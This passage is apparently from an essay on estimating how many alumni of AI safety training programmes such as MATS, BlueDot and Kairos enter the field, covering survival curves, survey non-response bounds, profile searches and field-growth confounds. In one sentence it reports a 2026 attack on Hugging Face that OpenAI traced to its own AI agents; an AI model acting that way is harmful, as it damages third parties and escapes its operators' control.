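The last column comes from multiplication. After one year, 94% have not entered. Of those, 90.4% also get through the second year without entering, which makes 85%. Continuing in the same way gives 76% and then 70%, so 30% enter within four years. In symbols, if *d* people enter in a year that *n* people began without having entered, the share who have entered by the end of year four is

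1 − (1 − *d*₁/*n*₁)(1 − *d*₂/*n*₂)(1 − *d*₃/*n*₃)(1 − *d*₄/*n*₄).

Adding the four yearly rates would give 34%, which is too high because each rate after the first applies only to those who remain.

The estimate is less certain for later years. One extra entrant in year four would raise the final figure by one percentage point, while one extra in year one would raise it by about 0.05 points. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 36%. The oldest cohort alone would give about 21% to 39%, so the younger cohorts add information. The pooled count has a much narrower interval, about 11% to 14%, but it doesn't contain the right answer.

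Anyone publishing such a curve should therefore print below it the number of people still under observation. Vervölgyi and colleagues recommend this for medical trials, and their paper also describes the method's assumptions.

### When later cohorts behave differently

Vervölgyi, Kromp and colleagues (2011), in *Reporting of loss to follow-up information in randomised controlled trials*, give two conditions for an unbiased estimate. The first is that people whose follow-up ends have the same chances of the outcome as people whose follow-up continues, which can fail when alumni stop answering. The second is that these chances don't depend on when someone joined, which can fail when the course, its applicants or the job market changes.

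In the invented example, the organiser's only data on year four come from the 100 people in the oldest cohort. The method assumes that the 800 newest people will enter at the same rate in their fourth year. If the newest cohort instead enters twice as fast, with 96 members entering in the first year rather than 48, the combined estimate rises only from 30% to 32%. That is too high for the older cohorts and, if the doubling continues, far too low for the newest one, which would reach 60%.

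Drawing a separate curve for each cohort makes the change visible. *Modeling conversion rates using Weibull and gamma distributions* (2019) recommends this for weekly cohorts of customers. Here the newest curve would reach 12% at one year and the other three 6%, and an organiser who saw that gap should not combine the cohorts. The curves would not show why the rate rose. Hiring might have picked up across the whole field.

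### People who go elsewhere

Many alumni will become software engineers, doctors or civil servants. Dropping them from the calculation on the day they take another job, as if their follow-up had ended, can badly inflate the result.

Suppose that 40 of the 100 members of the oldest invented cohort settle into other careers at the end of the first year and never enter. Thirty people still enter over the four years, so the right answer is 30%. But if the organiser drops the 40, the number left at the start of year two falls from 94 to 54, and the yearly entry rates become 6 out of 100, 9 out of 54, 9 out of 45 and 6 out of 36. Multiplying as before gives an estimate of 48%.

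Statisticians call the other careers competing events. *Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* explains that an estimate like the 48% describes an ideal world without competing events. Here, that means nobody takes another career and the 40 would have entered at the same rate as everyone else. The estimate is therefore of little use to a donor who wants to know what happened to the people on the course.

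The standard correction is the Aalen–Johansen estimator. It multiplies each year's entry rate by the share of the cohort who had neither entered nor left before that year, then adds up the results. In the example, the total is 6% + (54% × 16.7%) + (45% × 20%) + (36% × 16.7%), or 30%.

An easier solution for most courses is to keep people with other jobs in the denominator for as long as their cohort is under observation. This also gives 30%, and it captures later career changes that would be missed if those people were dropped. For example, an alumna who becomes a software engineer in year one can still enter the field in year three.

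People who never enter need no special treatment, because the curve just flattens out below 100%. However, the organiser can't tell someone who will never enter from someone who will enter in year seven, so "30% within four years" is a safer claim than "30% eventually". The organiser also can't report a meaningful median time to entry for everyone admitted, because fewer than half ever enter. They can report a median lag among entrants if they correct for truncation.

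### What a window does to MATS's results

MATS has data on cohorts of very different ages. MATS (2026), an analysis from May 2026, combines several years of its applications, mentor evaluations and alumni records. It names no author, but it is evidently an internal analysis by or for MATS, because it relies on MATS's private records and makes recommendations for its autumn 2026 selection.

One part covers MATS's alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, another part, uses a tracker of alumni publications instead of a survey. Numbers ending in .1 refer to fellows who continued into the extension phase after the main programme.

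| Cohort | Survey respondents | Any publication | Top conference paper | AI safety organisation | Published, according to tracker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 10 | 70% | 30% | 90% | – |
| 5.0 | 6 | 100% | 67% | 83% | 14 of 26 |
| 5.1 | 4 | 100% | 75% | 100% | 19 of 25 |
| 6.0 | 11 | 64% | 36% | 100% | 26 of 42 |
| 6.1 | 12 | 83% | 50% | 100% | 31 of 33 |
| 7.0 | 10 | 70% | 30% | 100% | 19 of 27 |
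| 7.1 | 20 | 75% | 30% | 90% | 37 of 46 |
| 8.0 | 15 | 40% | 13% | 100% | 10 of 21 |
| 8.1 | 18 | 33% | 22% | 94% | 47 of 75 |
| 9.0 | – | – | – | – | 12 of 87 |

In the survey, the publishing rate falls from 100% in cohort 5.0 to 33% in cohort 8.1, but the later cohort had less time to publish. MATS scheduled the eighth cohort's main programme for 16 June to 22 August 2025, so anyone from that cohort who answered in the third quarter was either still on the programme or had finished it less than six weeks earlier.

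The tracker supports this explanation. About 36% of survey respondents from the eighth cohort (8.0 and 8.1 combined) had published, while the later tracker lists publications for 57 of the cohort's 96 fellows, or 59%. By then, cohort 9.0 had the low figure, at 14%. MATS warns that the 9.0 fellows had had about six months to publish, compared with about two years for the 6.0 fellows.

However, the groups are tiny. The 100% for cohort 5.0 is based on six people, and one more respondent without a publication would have lowered it to 86%. Across 5.0 and 5.1, all ten respondents had published, but the tracker finds publications for only 33 of 51 fellows, so the people who answered were probably unusually successful. *MATS 8.0 Research Projects* (Michala, Filan and Kidd, 2025) gives the size of the eighth cohort as 98, so about a third of it responded. The survey's percentages are too rough to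 show how long publishing takes, but together with the tracker they are good evidence that a few months is too short a follow-up.

Papers at top conferences seem to take longer than publications in general. With the two phases of each cohort combined, roughly 18% of respondents from the eighth cohort had a top-conference paper, compared with 30% from the seventh, 43% from the sixth and 70% from the fifth. The fourth cohort, though older, had only 30%, so some of the variation may come from differences between cohorts or between the people who replied.

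Affiliation with a safety organisation barely changes, staying between 83% and 100%. But a funder would be wrong to conclude from these data that this outcome needs almost no follow-up period.

The eighth cohort's respondents were fellows at the time or had been until a few weeks earlier, so their affiliation may be the fellowship itself. The column also lists 17 of the 18 respondents from cohort 8.1 as working at a safety organisation, while the next column lists all 18 as employed by a frontier AI lab. Hardly anyone has both jobs at once, so the columns probably measure something other than current employment.

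The written summary doesn't match the data in two places. It puts the share at AI safety organisations at "50–80%+" across cohorts, although the lowest figure in the table is 83%. It also says that alumni credit MATS with improving their skills less often than with connections and a stronger CV, but skills have the most mentions in the accompanying counts, at 32, compared with 30 for a stronger CV and 24 for connections. Until MATS explains these discrepancies, the affiliation figures are best left out of any comparison.

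An earlier follow-up gives a more believable picture of jobs. MATS contacted the 36 fellows of extension phase 5.1 about five months after it ended, and 18 replied. Of these, 61% were working full-time on AI safety and 17% had no employment. This design is better than surveying all cohorts on one date because every fellow had had the same amount of time. However, the 61% depends on a broad definition of work, since a third of respondents were doing independent research and 22% were pursuing a PhD. Only 6% were at technical safety organisations by one count in the report, and about 17% were at established organisations by another. If entry means a job at an organisation, five months was too short for most of these fellows, even though they were much further along than people leaving a first reading group.

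### Placements divided by the wrong people

Many groups publish counts of placements and participants, and readers naturally divide one by the other to get a placement rate. That rate is meaningful only if both counts cover the same people.

Kairos's count of around 80 people in full-time roles covers all of its past programme data, but Kairos gives no matching total of participants. It expects to accept well over 500 people into SPAR's current round, but 80 out of 500, or 16%, isn't the share of participants in full-time roles, because none of those 500 had finished the round when Kairos counted the 80. Dividing by everyone who has ever taken part would be better, but it would repeat the mistake of the 12.4% in the invented example. Kairos's programmes have grown so quickly that recent participants would make up much of the total, which would make Kairos look worse than it is.

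The 80 probably also leaves out some people who took such roles and later left, since the search looked for people who are in them now. Kairos calls the number conservative and used a fairly strict definition of a mission-aligned organisation. To turn the count into a rate, Kairos would need round-by-round records for everyone it admitted, as described in the last section.

Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative reports that in the 2025–26 academic year it accepted more than 150 people into its introductory fellowships, and that more than 15 members were placed in paid fellowships and full-time roles. The group doesn't calculate a placement rate, but a reader could easily infer a rate of 10%.

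That would be wrong because the group accepted about 80 people in the autumn and 89 in the spring, so over half of the year's intake had only a few months to find a placement. Some of the people placed had also joined before that year. Parv, one of the year's success stories, did the Astra fellowship and is now chief of staff at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. He was already helping to run the group in 2024–25, when he and Yixiong wrote about its previous year.

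In that previous year, the group ran 16 cohorts of six to eight students, or 96 to 128 people. If all 15 placements came from them, the rate would be 12–16%. If the placements came from both years' intakes, it would be 5–6%. The 15 include temporary fellowships as well as jobs, so neither figure is an entry rate. The group could calculate an entry rate by checking what share of the autumn 2024 intake had started a first full-time role within 24 months of admission, and doing the same for each later term once its 24 months are up.

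## Alumni who can no longer be reached

To do that calculation, the Georgia Tech group would have to find out what the students it admitted in autumn 2024 are doing now. Some have graduated and lost their university email addresses. Others lost interest after a few weeks and won't open a message about AI safety. Those who now work in the field are the easiest to find, because they go to the same events as the organisers and often share friends with them.

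*Contact decay* is the fall over time in the share of alumni whom the organiser can find or who answer. It makes the follow-up period harder to choose than the last section suggested, because a longer wait gives more alumni time to enter the field but means fewer will respond.

Suppose a course admits 500 people, who enter at the rates used before, and the organiser emails all of them at the end of each year. Of the people who have entered, 80% always reply. Of the others, 80% reply after one year, 60% after two, 40% after three and 20% after four.

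| Years since admission | True entry rate | Share who reply | Entry rate among those who reply | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 80% | 6% | 5–25% |
| 2 | 15% | 63% | 19% | 12–49% |
| 3 | 24% | 50% | 39% | 19–70% |
| 4 | 30% | 38% | 63% | 24–86% |

The last column gives two entry rates, one assuming that none of the silent alumni have entered and one assuming that all of them have. After four years, the survey's figure is more than double the true one. The first survey was accurate but came too early to be of much use.

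MATS's records show something like this decay. About five months after extension phase 5.1 ended, 18 of its 36 fellows answered a follow-up. Roughly a year after the phase ended, MATS's alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025 had four respondents from 5.1. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the later survey lists people who came back for another round under their latest cohort, and the earlier follow-up included interviews. But the survey's response rates were also lower for older cohorts as a whole. Dividing the respondents by the number of fellows in MATS's publication tracker gives about 41% for the seventh cohort, 31% for the sixth and 20% for the fifth.

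Only about a third of the eighth cohort responded, although its members were still at MATS or had just left, and MATS surely had working email addresses for them. Many people don't fill in surveys, and keeping better address records won't change that.

### How far MATS's 78% could be from the truth

MATS's 2024 survey had a response rate of 46%. Of the 72 people who answered, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control (control means limiting the harm an AI system could do even if it has bad goals), and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Together these make up the 78% from the last section, or 56 people.

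If 72 people are 46% of the alumni, there were about 157 in total, and about 85 did not answer. If none of the 85 worked on alignment, the true share was 56 out of 157, or 36%. If all of them did, it was 141 out of 157, or 90%. In general, when a share *r* of alumni respond and a share *p* of those have the outcome, the true share lies between *rp* and *rp* + (1 − *r*).

The width of that range always equals the non-response rate, here 54 percentage points. Surveying ten times as many alumni with the same response rate would not narrow it. The usual margin of error for 72 people, about ten points either way, shrinks as more people respond, but it covers only chance variation in random sampling, and these 72 people chose to answer.

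Neither extreme is likely. If a quarter of the 85 alumni MATS didn't hear from worked on alignment, the overall share was 49%, and if half did, it was 63%. A majority of all alumni would require about 23 of the 85, which seems likely for people who had completed a selective research fellowship. "Most MATS alumni were working on alignment" is a fairly safe claim about 2024, but "almost four in five" depends on what those 85 were doing. If independent research is excluded, the range is 22% to 76%, so even the claim of a majority is in doubt.

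Alumni who don't answer surveys may have done better or worse than those who do. MATS's analysis of the 2025 survey describes its respondents as skewed towards engaged and successful people. But unsuccessful people sometimes have more reason to answer, and someone with a demanding new job at an AI company may ignore a long form. In the 2024 survey, 39% of respondents said job recommendations would help them. One had been applying for AI safety positions for years and had begun to doubt it was worthwhile. Another said MATS had left them feeling out of place in the AI safety community.

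MATS at least gives readers the numbers to work out the range. The 2026 audit of 17 programmes found only two that published a response rate for the survey behind their outcome claims, and MATS was one. However, its analysis of the 2025 survey reports 123 respondents and no response rate. That analysis also counts a blank answer as a "no", so an alumnus who skips the funding question lowers the funding rate, while one who ignores the whole survey doesn't affect it. Ryan Kidd said in 2026 that MATS was preparing an updated impact analysis, and the most useful addition would be the number of people invited from each cohort.

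### Keeping in touch

The easiest time to guard against losing touch with alumni is before the course starts. An application form can ask for a personal email address that will outlast the degree, a link to a public profile, and permission to contact applicants and look them up for a stated number of years. This assumes that people will keep the address and remember who is writing. Organisers also need these details from everyone admitted. If they collect them in the final session, they will lose touch with the people who dropped out, who are probably the least likely to enter the field.

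The next step is to contact alumni briefly on a fixed schedule. For most purposes, it is enough to ask whether they now work full-time on AI safety and, if so, when they started. Once someone has given a start date, the organiser can count them as having entered even if they never reply again. A Kaplan–Meier calculation can include everyone else up to the date of their last reply. But the result would be misleading for the invented course above, where most of the people who go silent haven't entered.

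High response rates are possible while people are still connected to the programme. Malengo (2025), a nonprofit that helps Ugandan students study in Germany, surveys its students twice a year and got an 89% response rate in September 2025. Those were current students, so the figure doesn't show how many will respond five years after graduating.

Generation, which trains people for jobs in 14 countries, is a closer comparison because it tracks graduates for up to five years. More than 4,000 alumni answered its 2024 survey, an average response rate of 41%, up from 27% the year before. In India and Kenya, the rate was closer to 60%.

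An improvement like that makes the newer figures better but harder to compare with the older ones. Suppose that 80% of the people who answer at the lower response rate have jobs, and that 60% of the extra people who answer at the higher one do. The reported employment rate would fall from 80% to 73% without anyone losing a job. An organiser who starts trying harder to reach alumni should expect results to look worse at first, and should tell donors so in advance.

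Offering introductions in a check-in may also get more alumni to reply. Many of MATS's respondents wanted job recommendations or research collaborators, so the offer would give people still trying to enter the field a reason to answer. It would appeal less to people who have moved on to something else, so it could introduce a new bias into the sample.

### Estimating what silent alumni are doing

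Some alumni will not respond whatever the organiser does. The organiser can estimate their outcomes in several ways, each of which relies on a different assumption about them.

The simplest method is to compare people who answered at once with people who needed reminders. Suppose a course has 100 alumni. 30 answer the first email, and 18 of them (60%) are in the field. After a reminder another 15 answer, of whom 6 (40%) are in the field, and phone calls reach 10 more, of whom 3 (30%) are. The remaining 45 never answer. The rate falls with each round and is 49% among all 55 respondents. If the last 45 resemble the ten people reached by phone, the true rate is about 41%.

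Reluctant respondents may differ from the non-respondents they are assumed to resemble, since they did eventually reply. Late replies are also few, and one or two can change a small percentage a lot. In MATS's 2024 data, one of 72 respondents (1.4%) worked on AI capabilities, meaning making AI systems more powerful. Two more alumni from the same cohorts chose that category in September 2024, too late for the analysis. Adding only these two would give 3 out of 74, or 4.1%. MATS argues that this would misrepresent the results, because several other alumni had also answered in September or later. MATS is right that late replies have to be included together or not at all, but reporting them all as a separate group would have told readers more than leaving them out.

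Organisers can weight survey answers using what they already know about everyone who took part, such as who finished the course. Suppose 100 people finished and 100 dropped out. Sixty finishers answer a survey, and 24 of them are in the field. Only 20 dropouts answer, and two of them are in the field. The unweighted rate is 26 out of 80, or about 33%, but finishers make up three-quarters of respondents and only half of participants. To correct for this, each finisher who answered counts as 1.67 people (100/60) and each dropout who answered counts as five (100/20). The weighted estimate is 40 finishers and 10 dropouts in the field, or 25% of the 200.

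More generally, each respondent's weight is one divided by their estimated probability of responding. The method assumes that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, those who answer and those who don't have equally good outcomes. If dropouts who entered the field are more willing to answer than other dropouts, the 25% is still too high. The estimate can also depend on very few people. Here the two dropouts in the field count as ten, and a third such dropout would raise the overall rate by 2.5 points.

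Accurate weighting depends on good records. BlueDot could not have separated finishers from dropouts in its 2022 course. By 2024, it was tracking attendance at each session and asking participants to tick off their readings, so it could separate the two groups in later cohorts.

A more elaborate version predicts each non-respondent's outcome with a statistical model. Klinger (2026) did this for a programme that supports small businesses, using signs of progress such as whether a business had started tracking its costs. For users who had answered the surveys, the model's predicted rate of impact came within a few percentage points of the rate they reported. Given one user who reported an impact and one who didn't, the model would score the first higher 83% of the time. Klinger then compared respondents and non-respondents on the same signs of progress. This check is sensible, but it can't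 detect differences that the usage data don't record. A reading group has far less data, and two students with perfect attendance may differ mainly in whether they want to change careers.

Some evidence from development economics also suggests that such predictions can be accurate and still miss a programme's effects. In *Estimating impact with surveys versus digital traces*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues studied a randomised trial of cash transfers in Togo. Surveys afterwards showed improvements in food security, mental health and how well-off people felt. Machine-learning predictions based on digital traces, such as phone use, were good at identifying who was poor before the transfers, but the effects estimated from predicted outcomes alone were generally not statistically significant. A model that can identify which alumni look like future researchers might similarly fail to detect that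 a course had changed anyone's path.

An organiser can test directly for non-response bias if one outcome is visible for everybody, as publications are in MATS's tracker. The fifth cohort's respondents, as described earlier, had published more often than the cohort as a whole. This gap disappears in the sixth cohort, where about 74% of respondents had published compared with 76% of everyone in the tracker, and in the seventh, where the figures are 73% and 77%. The tracker is several months newer than the survey, so everyone had more time to publish, which could be hiding some bias. Still, it would be a mistake to assume that the fifth cohort's skew applies to every cohort.

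The best remedy is probably to choose a few alumni who did not respond at random and try very hard to reach them. MATS could have drawn 20 names from the 85 who did not answer in 2024, then phoned them, written to them personally and asked their former mentors. If it had reached all 20 and found eight working on alignment, that would suggest about 34 of the 85, and an overall share of 57%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 47% to 67%. That interval would be less than half as wide as the original range of 36% to 90%.

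This method works without assuming that silent alumni resemble anyone else, as long as the organiser chooses whom to contact at random and reaches nearly all of them. If the organiser still can't reach five of the 20, that adds about 14 points of uncertainty. A commenter on the audit suggested paying rejected applicants $50 each to fill in a survey. Offering the same to 20 silent alumni would cost at most $1,000.

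Bass Connections, a Duke University programme in which students join research teams, sent its full survey to 1,220 alumni, and only 156 (13%) completed it. After closing the survey, the programme sent the others a single question, asking them to rate from 0 to 10 how far they agreed that Bass Connections had been a high-impact learning experience. A single question takes less of a busy person's time, but the people who answer it have still selected themselves, and their opinion of a programme doesn't show what they did afterwards. For an AI safety course, the single question should be about the person's current work.

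The audit prompted ML4Good, which runs short AI safety training programmes, to publish an impact assessment in 2026 that it had first used in a funding application. According to ML4Good's reply to the audit, the assessment gives a response rate, extrapolates to people who did not respond, and uses outcome measures chosen before the alumni survey went out. That is more than most programmes have done. How much weight an extrapolated figure deserves depends on what it assumes about non-respondents, and a careful reader would want to see the figure for respondents and the full possible range next to it.

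### Looking people up instead

The main alternative to asking alumni is to search for them, which doesn't require a reply and can cover people who left years ago. After its 2024 survey, MATS said it was separately researching where each of its alumni had ended up, because the survey was incomplete and the information was usually public.

Searching for alumni avoids the problem of non-response, but an organiser who finds no sign of AI safety work usually counts the person as not doing any. BlueDot counted its untraced alumni this way in its 36% figure, whereas MATS left alumni who didn't respond out of its 78% figure. If MATS had counted all of them as outside the field, its figure would also have been 36%. The match is a coincidence, since the two programmes admitted very different people, but a reader comparing 78% with 36% could think the programmes differed in quality when the gap came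 from how they counted missing alumni.

Some people in the field are hard to recognise from a public profile. One respondent to MATS's 2024 survey was about to join Anthropic to do safety research, but the job title would be "Member of Technical Staff", which doesn't indicate safety work. Another had returned to a PhD at Imperial College London and was trying to turn an idea from MATS into a thesis project, but a profile might list only the university and department. A third wanted to keep working on AI policy in the US government, where staff may have vague titles or reasons to keep their profiles sparse. A search that relied on job titles would miss all three.

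Profiles can also produce false positives, because people leave old jobs on them, list a few hours of volunteering as a position, or describe ordinary software work as "AI safety" because it sounds good. Temporary programmes are especially hard to classify. In Chris Clay's dataset, 72 of 647 fellows (11%) went on to another fellowship. Someone in a second fellowship is still involved, but whether they are "working in AI safety" depends on the definition.

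The same error rates distort the result much more when few alumni have entered the field. Suppose a search finds 80% of the alumni who are in the field and wrongly includes 5% of those who aren't. If 100 of a research fellowship's 300 alumni are in the field, the search finds 80 of them and wrongly adds 10 others. The result is 30%, close to the true 33%. If only 20 of an introductory course's 300 alumni are in the field, the search finds 16 and wrongly adds 14. The result is 10% instead of 7%, and almost half of the people on the list aren't in the field.

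Kairos dealt with false positives by having staff check every person its AI agent had identified. This check is essential for a reading group, but it can't find people the agent missed. To estimate how many there were, Kairos could check a random sample of the people the agent had ruled out. In a hypothetical programme with 2,000 past participants and 80 confirmed placements, staff might check 100 of the other 1,920 at random. Finding two people in the field would suggest about 38 missed placements. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 5 to 135, so staff would want a larger sample before publishing a correction.

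The source of the list of names also matters. BlueDot started with everyone it had admitted, and Kairos with its historical programme records. An outsider often has to search for profiles that mention a programme, and people who leave the field may remove it from theirs. Suppose 100 fellows finish a programme. Of these, 60 stay in the field and all mention the fellowship on their profiles, as do 15 of the 40 who leave. A search for the fellowship would find 75 people, 80% of them still in AI safety, although only 60% of all the fellows stayed.

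Clay's own figure in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, also around 80%, relies partly on data he extracted with AI tools. In the comments, he estimated that about 30 fellows (4.5%) worked at leading AI companies outside their dedicated safety teams, a distinction that public profiles often don't show. The audit dates his dataset to January 2024, which is probably too early, because Clay compares his result with a similar 78% from MATS that wasn't published until September 2024.

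He finds that similarity somewhat reassuring, but it is less reassuring than it looks. People who answer MATS surveys and people with detailed public profiles are likely to overlap, and both groups probably include too many people who stayed.

No published study seems to have checked profile searches against what AI safety alumni are actually doing. A programme with a survey could do this in a few days by searching for all its alumni without looking at their answers, then comparing the two for everyone who had replied. If 50 respondents say they work full-time on AI safety and the search finds 40 of them, it misses about a fifth. People who answer surveys may keep fuller profiles than people who don't, so the search probably misses a larger share among non-respondents. The random sample of non-respondents would also show how well the search works for this group, where it is most needed.

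### Consent and Talent Commons

People with public profiles did not necessarily expect a former reading group to record their careers for five years. The audit makes a similar point about application scores, which programmes collected to decide whom to admit. A programme needs either fresh consent from past applicants or a documented assessment that it has a legitimate interest in reusing the scores for research. The analysis should then use pseudonyms and not report on individuals. For future rounds, the audit recommends a checkbox on the application form.

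Kairos is building Talent Commons, a shared database of programme participants and job applicants that could take over some of this tracking. It is piloting the database with several organisations in the US, mainly to help employers and programmes find promising people, but hopes to use it later to track the impact of programmes. People will be able to see everything on their profiles, add to it, and opt out at any time. Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Contract Software Engineer*, an advertisement for someone to help build the database, lists MATS, Horizon (which runs a policy fellowship) and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours among those the database would connect. It also specifies access controls to protect sensitive career data. Kairos' *Contract Software Engineer*, another version of the advertisement, adds that participants will have their own dashboards and that the system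 will import records from tools such as Airtable, which many programmes use to store applications.

80,000 Hours has a similar problem with its own talent database. It advertised a job on Escape the City that includes improving the rules on where data come from, what people have consented to and how 80,000 Hours may use their information.

A shared database would solve some of the problems in this section. Evaluators could follow someone from a university group to MATS to a job without counting them twice, and people would need to update a changed email address only once. But people who have left for another career, unlike those looking for work, have almost no reason to keep their profiles current. Some of them will also opt out, as is their right. Their outcomes are then unknown, like those of people who don't answer a survey, so if 20% of a cohort opts out, the possible range for its entry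 rate is at least 20 percentage points wide.

Using one profile for both hiring and evaluation could also change what people put in it. Someone who hopes to be hired has good reason to sound committed to AI safety and to mention every course they have taken. Evaluators would get more reliable answers if they asked about current employment separately and kept the answers confidential from recruiters.

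## Separating a programme's effect from the growth of the field

Suppose an organiser traces every alumnus two years after a course and finds that far more of them work in AI safety than when they applied. The increase is real, but the course may not have caused any of it.

### What else could have raised BlueDot's figure

*Maturation* is change that comes with time in participants' own lives, such as finishing a degree or gaining skills. A *period effect* is a change that affects everyone at a particular time, as when a surge in funding creates jobs. *Selection* means that people who enrol already differ from people who don't, here by being more likely to enter the field.

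Maturation, a period effect or selection could each alone have raised BlueDot's count from 18 to 123 of the 342 people it admitted. In each of the following invented scenarios, 105 of the other 324 join the count without needing the course. Under maturation, 210 were students who graduated by 2024, and half of them took the AI safety jobs they had been studying for. Under a period effect, 105 had been qualified all along, and organisations finally had the money to hire them. Under selection, 105 had already decided to change careers, or even lined up a job, and took the course to prepare.

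BlueDot's evidence is most useful on selection, because 85 of the 105 newcomers had written on their application forms that they wanted to work in AI safety. BlueDot made offers to 76% of applicants, so the group mostly reflects who chose to apply rather than whom BlueDot selected. However, the post doesn't say how many keen applicants never entered. If 200 of the 324 were keen, then 43% of the keen people entered and 16% of the others did. If 300 were keen, the figures would be 28% and 83%, and it would be hard to argue that prior interest explained much. BlueDot could find the missing number by counting its old application forms.

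The CVs submitted with those forms could also show how much maturation mattered. If people who graduated before 2022 entered the field as often as people who graduated between the two counts, finishing a degree probably wasn't the main cause. BlueDot hasn't published that comparison either.

The course is most likely to have made a difference for the 20 newcomers who had expressed no interest in an AI safety career, since their earlier intentions can't explain why they entered the field. But ChatGPT came out in November 2022, between the two counts, and led many people to think about AI for the first time. Comparing someone's plans from January 2022 with their later career can show that they changed their mind, but not whether the course, the news or a friend was the reason.

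BlueDot's only comment on period effects is that graduates now have far more opportunities. It gives this as one of two reasons to expect more from its later courses. The other is that the courses have improved, with better exercises, trained facilitators and a policy of disbanding discussion groups with low attendance. If later cohorts do enter the field more often, either or both of these reasons could explain it.

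### How fast has the field grown?

The fullest head count of the field is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). McAleese looked at each listed organisation's staff page, LinkedIn and published work, then made what he calls an intuitive guess at how many full-time-equivalent staff work on AI safety there. He estimated a total of about 1,100 for 2025, with 600 doing technical work and 500 working on policy, governance and advocacy. His 2022 estimates were 300 and 100 respectively.

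Growth from 400 to 1,100 staff in three years is about 40% a year. That is probably too high, because the newer list includes organisations McAleese left out in 2022. According to the founding dates on the list, organisations that existed by the end of 2022 account for about 680 of the staff. If they had always been that size, the field would have grown by only 17% a year. That is probably too low, because many of them have hired since then. McAleese made the same assumption when he fitted his own growth curves, which give 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for the rest. He accepts that this makes the early years look too large, since it counts 30 people at Google DeepMind in every year from 2010.

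One reader noticed that McAleese keeps revising his estimates for past years upwards, and calculated that the current total might be too low by 50–100%. McAleese attributed the revisions partly to adding organisations and partly to his new assumption about their size. He doesn't seem to have published an update for 2026.

If the field grew by 17–40% a year, it gained roughly 250 to 385 posts between 2022 and 2024, and BlueDot's 105 newcomers would equal between a quarter and two-fifths of that increase. Their actual share of new staff was smaller, because organisations also hire to replace people who leave, and because BlueDot may have counted people working outside the organisations on McAleese's list. But even if one online course supplied only a tenth of the field's new staff, it must either be remarkably effective or have enrolled many of the people the field was about to hire anyway.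 Selection probably explains much of BlueDot's result, since many of the newcomers already wanted these careers.

Funding has grown faster than the head count. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) puts the combined giving of 13 funders at about $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. Manifund warns that many of the numbers are best guesses and that some money is counted twice because funders give to one another.

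Applications to training programmes have also risen quickly. SPAR's rose from 2,400 to 6,000. Kairos says that many of the people behind this increase cite recent events such as Claude Mythos, a powerful model from Anthropic, or the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI traced to its own agents. One of MATS's leaders wrote in November 2025, in *AI safety undervalues founders*, that applications for its fellowship were growing 1.8-fold a year, while "deployed research talent" was growing only 1.25-fold.

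| Series | Period | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| People working on AI safety, from McAleese's lists | 2022 to 2025 | 17–40% a year |
| "Deployed research talent", from *AI safety undervalues founders* | To late 2025 | 25% a year |
| Applications to MATS, from the same post | To late 2025 | 80% a year |
| Applications to SPAR, from Kairos | Six months to September 2026 | 150% in half a year |
| Commitments by Coefficient Giving | 2024 to 2025 | 109% |
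| Commitments by Coefficient Giving | 2025 to 2026, expected | At least 185% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, from Manifund | 2023 to 2026 | 25% a year |

None of these series counts job openings, which are what alumni need. Funding is an imperfect substitute because a grant made in one year can pay for jobs in the next two. A single grant can also make up a large share of a year's total. Coefficient Giving expects to commit $1 billion in 2026, and about a sixth of that is a $160 million grant to an organisation called Resolution. Some of the money pays for training, which produces more candidates as well as a few jobs. Asya Bergal writes that her team at Coefficient Giving gave over $150 million in 2025 to capacity building, meaning work that brings more people into the field. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's giving fell from $41 million in 2024 to $35 million in 2025, so anyone relying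 on that funder alone would wrongly conclude that the field shrank that year.

### A better job market that looks like a better curriculum

In this invented example, a course admits 100 similar people every year and has no effect on anyone's career. Each year, all participants who haven't yet entered the field have the same chance of entering it, whenever they took the course. That chance rises as the field grows, from 5% in the first year to 8%, 12%, 16% and 20% in the next four.

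| Cohort | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Entered within three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts in year 1 | 5% | 8% | 12% | – | – | 23% |
| Starts in year 2 | – | 8% | 12% | 16% | – | 32% |
| Starts in year 3 | – | – | 12% | 16% | 20% | 41% |

The last column uses the same multiplication as the Kaplan–Meier estimate. For the first cohort, 95% × 92% × 88% is 77%, so 23% have entered. For the cohort that starts in year three, 88% × 84% × 80% is 59%, so 41% have entered.

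Now suppose the organiser rewrote the syllabus just before the third cohort, and entry rose from 23% to 41%. The organiser followed both cohorts for three years and lost touch with nobody, so the methods in the last two sections aren't needed here. The increase is 18 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 31, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the increase could be due to a better syllabus or a better job market, and the interval doesn't help distinguish between them.

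Two results cast doubt on crediting the new syllabus with the whole improvement. The second cohort had already reached 32% on the old syllabus, so half of the improvement came before the change. And in year three, people from the first cohort entered the field at the same 12% rate as people who had just started on the new syllabus. Comparing cohorts in the same calendar year is useful because they face the same job market, but by then the first cohort had had two more years to gain experience. If experience helps people get jobs, the new cohort's equal rate may mean that the syllabus deserves some credit.

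### Why the data can't separate the trends

An organiser might hope that a statistical model could sort this out by estimating a separate effect for the cohort, the calendar year and the time since the course started. The obstacle is that anyone who knows two of these can work out the third:

calendar year = start year + years since starting.

Someone who started in 2023 reaches two years of experience in 2025, so nobody can measure the effect of an extra year of experience while holding both the cohort and the calendar year fixed.

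The table above would look almost the same if the job market had never changed. Suppose instead that the course kept improving, so that each cohort's yearly chance of entry was 4 percentage points higher than the previous cohort's, and that everyone's chance rose by another 4 points with each year of experience. If the first cohort started at 4%, its chances would be 4%, 8% and 12%, the second cohort's would be 8%, 12% and 16%, and the third's would be 12%, 16% and 20%. Only the first cell would differ from the table, at 4% instead of 5%, which is one person in a cohort of 100.

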